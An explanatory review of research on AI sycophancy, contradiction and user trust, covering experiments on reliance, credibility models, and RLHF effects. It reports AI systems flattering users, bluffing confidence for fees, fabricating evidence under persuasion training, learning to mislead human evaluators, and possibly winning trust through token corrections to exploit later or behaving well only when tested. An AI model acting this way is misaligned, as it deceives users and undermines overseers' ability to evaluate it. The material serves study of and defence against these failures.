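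When an AI guesses instead of refusing to answer questions it doesn't know, all its answers become less dependable. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, it gives 24 wrong answers, and 71% of its answers are right. If the second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the rest, it gives two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right. A user has far more reason to accept an answer from the second model. But a low rate of wrong guesses isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would never guess wrongly.

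## Whether users can learn when to rely without being told who was right

Users can act on differences in reliability only if they know about them. The most direct way to find out is through outcome feedback, or learning after a decision which answer was correct. On one view, feedback teaches people when to rely on an AI and disagreement does not. When an AI contradicts someone on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. People who never learn the answer have only their own confidence and the AI's arguments to go on, and both can mislead. Lu and Yin's finding that participants stopped judging a model by its agreement with them once they knew its accuracy fits this view.

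### Advisers that contradicted people equally often

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text and answered each one again. The adviser had hidden instructions about which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, regardless of its earlier record.

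Every adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four chats and contradicted them in the other two. For these chats, the researchers chose two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. The adviser that was always right therefore contradicted people only when they were wrong, and the one that was never right made only false objections. Because the advisers contradicted people equally often but with different accuracy, this is close to the strong test of the credibility view described earlier.

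The table shows how often the adviser changed people's answers in the fifth chat. Experiment 3 did not include an adviser that was right half the time, and Experiment 4 did not include one that was never right.

| Experiment | Learned correct answers? | Initial confidence | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
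| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

When people were told who was right, they relied much more on an AI that had been right. Without that feedback, they did not rely significantly more on an AI whose contradictions had been correct than on one whose contradictions had been false, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

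The experiments were a hard test of learning without feedback, though, because the researchers chose equal numbers of confident right and confident wrong answers. Participants therefore couldn't use their confidence to tell which adviser was better. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did learn to tell good human advisers from poor ones without feedback. Anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was written, for example, can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is a poor one. Chatbot users might learn the same way in subjects they know well. The experiments show that contradiction isn't enough to teach users when to rely on an adviser if their own confidence is a poor guide.

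### What people learned from feedback

In Experiment 3, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence, so everyone who changed their answer was accepting wrong advice. Feedback that the adviser had been right four times raised the share who changed their answer from 38% to 67%, and feedback that it had been wrong four times lowered the share from 48% to 21%. Feedback therefore affected which adviser's wrong advice people accepted, but the average share across the two advisers was nearly the same, at about 44% with feedback and 43% without.

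Learning about the adviser is still useful if advisers that have been right tend to stay right, but it doesn't teach people which of its answers to believe. In Experiment 1, where the adviser argued for the correct answer in about half of the last chats, people accepted 76% of its true claims and 82% of its false ones. When the adviser had always been right before, they accepted 96% of its false claims. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the chat and 47% after it.

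Feedback therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing how credible people found the adviser. Under the rival account, contradiction works the same way, but with feedback the credibility was based on evidence of accuracy. Feedback could improve discrimination (d′) only if people learned from it which kinds of question the AI gets wrong, and they couldn't learn that from four chats with an adviser that was equally accurate on every topic.

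In another part of Experiment 3, the AI gave a one-line hint naming an answer, with no reasons. Among people who got feedback, 25% switched to the wrong answer if earlier hints had always been right, and 6% did if earlier hints had always been wrong. So people could learn from an AI's record without conversation. Conversation made the AI more persuasive whatever its record. Over all conditions, conversations changed 42% of answers, and hints changed 17%.

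Reliance on the AI also began high. In Experiment 4, the AI changed people's answers in 83% of the first chats in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four chats in which the AI had been right, the figure was 90%, but the rise was not statistically significant. That comparison is slightly unfair because the AI was right more often in the first chat than in the last. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, the figure rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A good record may therefore have increased trust somewhat, but the clearest effect of feedback was to reduce reliance on advisers that had made mistakes.

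Human advisers gained little from a good record, perhaps because they explained correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the chats where they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the AI.

### Doubts that did not change behaviour

People without feedback could sometimes recognise a bad argument. In the first chat of Experiment 2, before the adviser had a track record, it changed people's minds 88% of the time when it was right to contradict them and 54% of the time when it was wrong. The adviser's reasons seem to have made the difference, because in Experiment 3, where people got only hints, those without feedback switched to 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones.

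This ability depended on how confident people were in their initial answer. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones for people who were 90% confident, but only one point more persuasive for people who were 50% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is when its reasons will help them least to judge whether it is right.

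Participants who had resisted false arguments did not become warier of the adviser that made them. Some did form doubts, but these did not stop people from following bad advice. In Experiment 2, participants rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect at 3.0 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had never been right, yet they followed both equally often in the last chat. In Experiment 1, participants who got feedback rated the adviser that was never right only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its answer. They were also no more confident that it had been instructed to mislead them than that it was making honest mistakes.

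Flattery may have helped the AI overcome such doubts. The researchers had a language model label features of 3,563 conversations. When the AI contradicted someone, its odds of changing their mind were about 2.5 times as high if its opening message flattered them. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that it changed people's minds, although the analysis adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. But the AI could contradict and flatter a user in the same message, so a willingness to disagree doesn't rule out flattery.

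### Updating beliefs and acting on them

Even regular feedback may change beliefs slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each trial, people chose whether to let a simulated AI answer for them, saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on the three tasks.

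The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian rule. Someone who begins with a belief p₀ that the AI will be right, held as firmly as if they had already seen S cases, should after c correct answers and f failures believe

p = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

If p₀ is 80% and S is 10, four failures should lower the belief to 8/14, or 57%. On average, people's beliefs moved about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would be a drop to 69%.

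This may help explain why so many people in Jones and colleagues' first experiment still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times. They were unsure of their last answer, which had perhaps a 60% chance of being right. If they thought the adviser was 57% accurate, keeping their answer would be slightly better, but if they thought it was 69% accurate, they should switch.

People decided whether to let the AI answer mainly by how accurate they believed it was. They also carried these beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. People may therefore trust an AI more on travel after it proves right about grammar, even though its accuracy on travel could be quite different.

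*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change at all after feedback. The estimates that did change moved almost as far as the Bayesian rule required (a slope of 0.95, compared with 0.49 overall). Selecting only the estimates that changed makes people look more responsive than they were, and some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. But people whose estimates never moved ended each task about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

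Biswas and colleagues distinguish between beliefs that don't change, beliefs that change too little, and beliefs that change without affecting reliance. Each calls for a different remedy. A running tally of the AI's mistakes might help someone whose belief hasn't changed, but it would do less for the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who already rated the adviser as unreliable and followed it anyway.

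### Agreement, confidence and warnings

Without feedback, an AI's agreement may change what people think of themselves more than what they think of the AI. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, saw an algorithm's prediction and then revised their own. In ten difficult cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the algorithm agreed with the participant one, five or nine times. Some participants learned whether each defendant had been rearrested.

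How often the algorithm agreed with people had little effect on how much they relied on it in 15 new cases. But among those who received no feedback, people it had agreed with five times were 0.38 points more confident in their own predictions, on a five-point scale, than people it had agreed with once. This effect disappeared with feedback. An agreeable AI could do harm even if users don't trust it more, because they become more confident in unchecked answers.

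Feedback also reduced reliance on the algorithm. In the group the algorithm had agreed with least, people who had received feedback matched its predictions in 66% of the new cases, compared with 76% for people who had not. Fogliato and colleagues did not measure reliance on right and wrong predictions separately, so it is unclear whether this reduction was an improvement.

A general warning is a poor substitute for feedback. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify shapes or pick out fake images, first alone and later with a simulated AI. The AI was about 90% accurate at first, declined in stages to 45% and then recovered. Some participants were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They agreed with 44% of its wrong advice and 85% of its right advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the others. In a more detailed analysis,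 the warned group benefited slightly less from right advice, with no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice.

Trust fell when the AI got worse, according to the study's results and conclusion, though the abstract reports that it rose. When the AI improved, trust did not recover, but people performed as well with its help as they had earlier. They had apparently gone back to using its advice even though they trusted it less than before.

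### Correction without lasting skill

An AI that corrects users could still help them in the long run if they learned to spot such mistakes themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

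The chatbot tried to persuade people who were wrong and reinforced the views of those who were right. The researchers had already removed the six items it misjudged, so it contradicted people almost only when they were wrong. People changed their minds in 81% of conversations when they had been wrong, and kept their answer in 99% when they had been right. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points on average.

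Participants did not get better at judging news without the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of a session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points over the same period, mostly because they missed more fake items.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so fatigue or boredom may have caused some of this decline. The smaller change at the start of sessions suggests that much of the problem was temporary. The study is better evidence that correction failed to build a skill than that it destroyed one.

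Spotting fake news is also different from knowing when to believe an AI. Participants had almost no wrong advice to reject, so the study did not measure the second skill. But the two are related, because someone who can't judge a news item alone will find it hard to notice when a chatbot misjudges one. Users may be unable to tell whether they have learned. One participant believed the chatbot had taught them to compare sources, although the group as a whole had not improved.

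People can also carry an AI's mistakes into later work. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had used a biased AI in a classification task kept making more mistakes than unassisted people after they lost access to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning had little effect in the first phase of a similar task. People who were warned misclassified 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for people who weren't. In the second phase, the figures were 15% and 24%. This is a better result for warnings than Peters and Scharlau's, but the benefit didn't appear until the second phase.

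### Contradiction as a reason to check

Defenders of contradiction can reply that it helps users get the feedback they lack. A user who is told they are wrong has a reason to look up the answer and find out whether the AI was right. Jones and colleagues could not have detected this benefit, because they told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted using them.

Contradictions could help users a lot by prompting them to check answers, which an AI that always agrees would never do. In the earlier example, the user gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the selective AI contradicts them 31 times, 24 of them correctly. By looking up only those 31 answers, the user would find 24 of their 30 mistakes and learn that the AI's objections are right 77% of the time. Even ten checks would usually distinguish this AI from the one that objects too readily, whose objections are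 right only 41% of the time.

But users who check only contradictions learn nothing about the mistakes the AI agreed with. In this example, the AI agreed with six, and the user has no reason to check any of them. To learn how far to trust the AI's agreement, users would also have to check some of the answers it agrees with.

There is little evidence that people check when an AI contradicts them. None of the experiments in this section recorded whether people looked things up more often after contradiction than after agreement. The closest evidence is from the experiment in which people searched more often after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, but those hedges expressed doubt about the AI's answer, not the user's. In another study, most participants never opened the links they were given.

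People can also question the AI itself. Participants asked probing questions in about half of Jones and colleagues' conversations. The AI backed down in 8% of conversations when it argued for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when it argued for a true one, so backing down was a strong sign that its claim was false. However, almost half of these cases concerned a single question about sourdough, and GPT-5, the newer model used in Experiment 4, never backed down in 702 conversations. Backing down is also much weaker evidence when an ordinary chatbot does it, because the chatbot may abandon a correct answer under pressure, as Naveed and Fain's default chatbot often did.

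A contradiction that comes with evidence may even discourage users from checking for themselves. In Rani and colleagues' study, the share of users' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28.5% over the four weeks, while the share that questioned it rose from 13% to 18% and then fell to 16%. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching. One participant said the chatbot had stressed the need to check several sources, then added, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive".

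Questions from the chatbot may encourage more independent thought. Where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people later did somewhat better at spotting fakes on their own (correlation 0.29), though they tended to do slightly worse while using the chatbot. Telling people to check sources had a weaker association with later accuracy (0.13), which could be due to chance. The researchers examined 21 strategies and assigned none at random, so the result for guiding questions could also be due to chance.

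Contradiction is most likely to lead to useful feedback when checking is quick and gives a clear answer. Biswas and colleagues give running code and following citations as examples of checks that users can already make. A programmer who is told that a function will fail can run it and learn something about how reliable the AI is, but someone who is told they were unfair to a friend may have only another opinion to check that against.

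## Whether an AI could use disagreement to win trust and then exploit it

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who learned that an adviser had been right four times then accepted nearly all of the adviser's false claims. An adviser who wanted to mislead someone might therefore benefit from first correcting some of that person's mistakes. Economists have analysed this strategy in human advisers since the 1980s. There is little direct evidence so far on whether training could produce it in an AI, which depends largely on what developers reward.

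### Building credibility and cashing in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they can benefit from exploiting that reputation.

The most profitable time to exploit a client's trust depends on the stakes. Suppose an adviser profits from a client's mistakes, and the client will leave after one bad tip. A mistake on any of the first nine decisions would earn the adviser $10, and a mistake on the tenth would earn $1,000. Misleading the client early would gain $10 but forfeit the chance of $1,000, so the adviser does best by giving nine honest tips, some of which contradict the client's own plans, and lying about the tenth decision. A client who judges the adviser by the first nine tips will trust the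 tenth most.

Criminals already win people's trust in order to exploit it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which operators win a victim's affection and then steer them to a fake investment platform. The platform shows the victim small early gains, and often lets them withdraw real money, before the operators press for much larger sums.

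*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarises Bénabou and Laroque's later version of Sobel's model, in which even honest advisers make mistakes, so one bad tip no longer proves dishonesty. The dishonest adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

### How much a useful contradiction proves

Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an adviser is honest or dishonest, and the adviser then correctly points out a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

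new odds of honesty = old odds × h / d,

where h is the chance that an honest adviser would have pointed out the mistake and d is the chance that a dishonest one would have. The table assumes that an honest adviser points out 80% of the user's mistakes.

| Share of mistakes a dishonest adviser points out | Chance the adviser is honest after one useful contradiction | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|
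| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

If a dishonest adviser imitates an honest one perfectly, a hundred useful contradictions would show that the adviser was competent but leave the user as unsure of its motives as before.

The user can still predict how the adviser will behave on similar questions. Suppose an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, and a dishonest one is equally accurate on small matters but always misleads the user on large ones. If the user initially thinks both types are equally likely, then after a long run of good advice on small matters, they should expect a 90% chance of good advice on the next small matter but only a 45% chance on the next large one. Someone who extrapolates from the record would expect 90% for both.

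Contradicting a user is stronger evidence of honesty when a dishonest adviser would lose something by doing it. A shop loses a sale when its chatbot talks a customer out of an expensive purchase, but a chatbot can correct a date in a history essay without any such loss.

A dishonest adviser's imitation of an honest one also benefits users, because an adviser who needs a good reputation has to give less biased advice while building it. Morris calls this the discipline effect. If the adviser never gets a chance to exploit the user's trust, the user may never be worse off.

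### How reputation distorts honest advice

Morris's main result is that concern for reputation can lead honest advisers to lie too. For example, a social scientist who is not racist may believe that affirmative action is an ill-conceived policy. Opposing it would make a policy maker more likely to suspect racism and discount the scientist's later advice, so the scientist may recommend it instead. If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice carries no information.

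Biased advisers favour one recommendation, so making the opposite recommendation always improves an adviser's reputation, even if it turns out to be wrong. A user who suspects a chatbot of flattery will see agreement as a sign of bias, so disagreeing would improve the chatbot's reputation.

To apply the model to chatbots, suppose a user is right half the time. The user thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest, with 80% accurate judgment, or a flatterer that always agrees. The user later learns the correct answer.

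| What happened | Chance the AI is honest |
|---|---|
| It agreed, and the user was right | 44% |
| It agreed, and the user was wrong | 17% |
| It contradicted the user, who was wrong | 100% |
| It contradicted the user, who was right | 100% |

The AI loses credibility even when it correctly agrees, and a false objection improves its reputation for honesty as much as a sound one does. If training rewarded that reputation, the AI could learn to object more often than its evidence justified. The example leaves out that false objections also damage its reputation for competence, which would limit this tendency. The example also applies only to users who suspect flattery, and many users see an agreeable chatbot as objective.

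*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes the opposite distortion, in which subjective evaluations give workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinions. A firm may do better to drop performance incentives altogether so that workers stay honest.

### What approval ratings reward

Chatbot training can reward agreement, as Prendergast's firm does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the second model rates highly. If the raters prefer agreement, the chatbot learns to agree.

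OpenAI withdrew a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

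Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Several changes came at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed, but the episode shows that users' approval can fail to reveal sycophancy.

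Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model endorse more of its users' mistakes. In an idealised version of the process,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀.

Here, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over responses that agree with the mistake, and m₀ is the same average over responses that correct it, where r is a response's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed with a mistake half the time before training will agree with it two thirds of the time afterwards.

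Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave agreement higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimising for approval therefore discourages contradiction often enough to be a problem, though not always.

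Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to believe the mistake in the question. They have not tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings call for particular caution, because users give them to answers to their own questions.

### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

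Training an AI on human approval can also reward it for making its errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and ten minutes for a program. The table compares their judgments of the models' outputs before and after RLHF.

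| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests that imitate human checks | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

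Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change at −1.8 points for the model whose approval rose by 9.4. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose by more than their overall approval, so their acceptance of right outputs must have risen by less or fallen. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, meaning discernment fell. This calculation is approximate because Wen and colleagues measured acceptance of wrong outputs only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

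The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that training an AI for approval can make people worse at judging its answers, even when nobody intends to deceive them. The researchers did not study disagreement, and their models had no chance to build a reputation with any one person.

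### Rewards for trust, retention or apparent independence

To reduce flattery, a developer might stop rewarding an AI for users' approval and instead reward it when users say they trust it, keep using it or describe it as independent. This could favour frequent disagreement that takes little effort and carries little risk. That is an inference from the economic models and from what users seem to like, and no experiment has tested it.

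A user might share a business plan with nine small errors that would cost $10 each and a pricing mistake that would cost $1,000. An AI that corrected the small errors and praised the pricing would catch 90% of the mistakes but prevent only 8% of the losses. The user would see it disagree nine times, be right to accept each correction, and hear nothing unwelcome about the main idea. If users rated this AI as more independent than one that criticised the pricing, training on those ratings would reinforce its behaviour, even if the AI had no plan to deceive anyone.

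A neutral tone could help an AI hide its agreement, since Sun and Wang found that a chatbot that adapted to users' views seemed more authentic when its tone was neutral. Rewarding an AI for retaining users would also discourage serious criticism, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were less likely to return to a critical AI.

Rewarding an AI for winning users' trust might produce ordinary flattery rather than token disagreement, since most experiments have found that people trust agreeable chatbots more. Token disagreement would emerge only if enough users were suspicious of constant agreement but still disliked having their main ideas challenged.

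### Tests of models with a reason to mislead

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model learns to contradict users to win trust that it later exploits. The nearest test concerns an AI's stated confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. Before each task, the AI reports high or low confidence, and the user has to hire it to find out whether it will succeed.

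Arghal and colleagues prove that the AI always reporting honestly cannot be an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed the AI always reported honestly, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The AI could then claim high confidence on hard tasks without damaging its reputation for honesty.

The researchers put a language model in the AI's position and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed 12 to 16 percentage points more often once the immediate fee mattered enough compared with future fees, which suggests that it took its reputation into account. Admitting that a task is too hard can win trust in this game, much as a useful contradiction can, because an AI that always bluffed would never admit it. But some of the model's admissions may have come from honesty rather than concern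 for its reputation. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks.

The incentive also made the model's confidence reports less informative on real mathematics questions. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it. The experiments simulated the user with a formula. Because the game supplied the incentive to mislead, the results show how one model responded to such an incentive but do not show whether ordinary training would create one.

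Other models have not acted strategically when they had the chance. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message about it to a receiver, whose goal was to guess the number. The models' payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount. In theory, the sender should give only a range. The models instead tended to report the number plus the fixed amount, which a receiver could subtract.

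Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference. With a hint about how many ranges to use, the reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they seem to have had the ability but not used it unprompted. But each game lasted one round, so the models could not build a reputation and then exploit it.

Rewarding a model for changing minds can quickly make it dishonest. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey. The reward depended mainly on how far the prosecutors moved another model, acting as a juror, towards conviction. When the juror's initial estimate of the chance of guilt was 10%, the prosecutors' fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six over 100 training steps.

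These prosecutors used false information in nearly every case after training against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Because they had to overcome disagreement, the result is a reason not to reward an AI whenever a user accepts its contradictions. Not all of the false information was deliberate deception, because the models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. No humans took part, and people might have caught false claims that the juror accepted.

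### Attacks that exploit accumulated trust

An outsider could exploit users' trust even if the AI had learned nothing about deception. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, simulated an attacker who corrupts an AI's output at chosen moments. In the simulation, early errors made users stop following the AI, which ended the attacker's influence. After a run of accurate answers, users checked less and could miss a large error. More frequent attacks were therefore not always more effective. The logic is the same as Sobel's, but the simulation relied on assumptions about how users respond, not observations of real people.

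Friendliness may win such trust more easily than disagreement. Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a human operator and a language model, and told them both were human. The participants trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The model had behaved like a friendly, supportive companion. Someone trying to exploit lonely people would probably start with sympathy, but corrections might work better on a professional wary of flattery.

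### Rewarding correct answers

Developers can reward a model for being correct rather than for seeming correct. When Wen and colleagues did this, using questions with known answers, the model was correct more often and its mistakes misled people far less often.

The remedy works only where someone can check the answer. A model could learn to be accurate on questions with known answers and still flatter people about their relationships or business plans. An AI building trust strategically would also score well, because it would be honest whenever a check was likely.

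Correct training examples can also teach a model the wrong behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The model learned to confirm users' wrong answers as well. To prevent this, the examples needed to include users who were wrong.

### Scoring false objections

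An AI that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a test in which every user is wrong. Training against sycophancy can make models more likely to reject correct suggestions too. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions when their own first answer was wrong. Training models to reason about their uncertainty raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model.

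*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that making models yield less to unsupported pressure often made them less willing to change their answers when users offered good evidence. The two behaviours seem to rely on some of the same parts of the network, so they may be hard to separate.

Developers can at least train and test models to agree with users who are right and disagree with users who are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used equal numbers of users who were right and users who were wrong in training, to stop models from learning to disagree with everyone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately scores how often users' objections change a model's right answers to wrong ones and how often they change its wrong answers to right ones.

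Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from a response's reward when the response agrees with a user who is wrong. Agreement with a user who is right carries no penalty, so the rule doesn't encourage blanket disagreement. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if the reward already favours correction. They have not tested this full remedy in training. The remedy would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often only implied, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

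These scores should also reflect how much each mistake matters. Otherwise, the AI that corrected nine small errors in the business plan would score very well. Deciding what matters is harder than checking a fact, but even a rough weighting would give an AI less to gain from objecting only to trivia.

### Comparing low and high stakes

Based on the economic models, researchers could test an AI by giving it the same kinds of questions when it has little to gain from misleading the user and when it has a lot. For example, they could ask a shopping assistant to review a customer's mistaken reasons for buying a cheap cable and an expensive computer. If it corrected the customer about the cable but agreed about the computer, its good record on small purchases would not be a reliable sign of how it handles larger ones.

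Rare deception would be hard to find. If an AI misled users in 1% of high-stakes cases, 100 independent tests would miss it 37% of the time. It would take about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An AI that could recognise the tests might behave well in all of them.

Examining a model's internal activity might get around this, but Wen and colleagues had little success with it. Their detector did little better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

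### Measuring discernment instead of trust

A developer could instead test an AI's users on new advice and reward the AI for how well they tell good advice from bad (their d′). The AI could not raise this score just by winning their trust. The test advice would have to come from another source, because an AI that wrote the test advice itself could raise the score by making its errors obvious.

This would be slow and expensive because every measurement needs people. But better discernment would also help users resist the AI they had learned it from, at least on similar questions.

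Making users more suspicious would help less. Arghal and colleagues calculate that their model's reports destroyed 68% of the value that users could have gained from an honest AI. Even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could have recovered only 29% of that loss, because the reports lacked the information needed to make good decisions.

### What developers' rules cover

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

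A rule requiring honesty could cover more than a rule against sycophancy, which would not by itself prevent token disagreement or limit false objections. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists honesty and transparency among the Model Spec's principles. If an AI notices a fatal flaw in a plan but mentions only the typos, it gives the user a false impression even though everything it writes is true. To enforce an honesty rule here, the developer would have to show that the AI had noticed the flaw.
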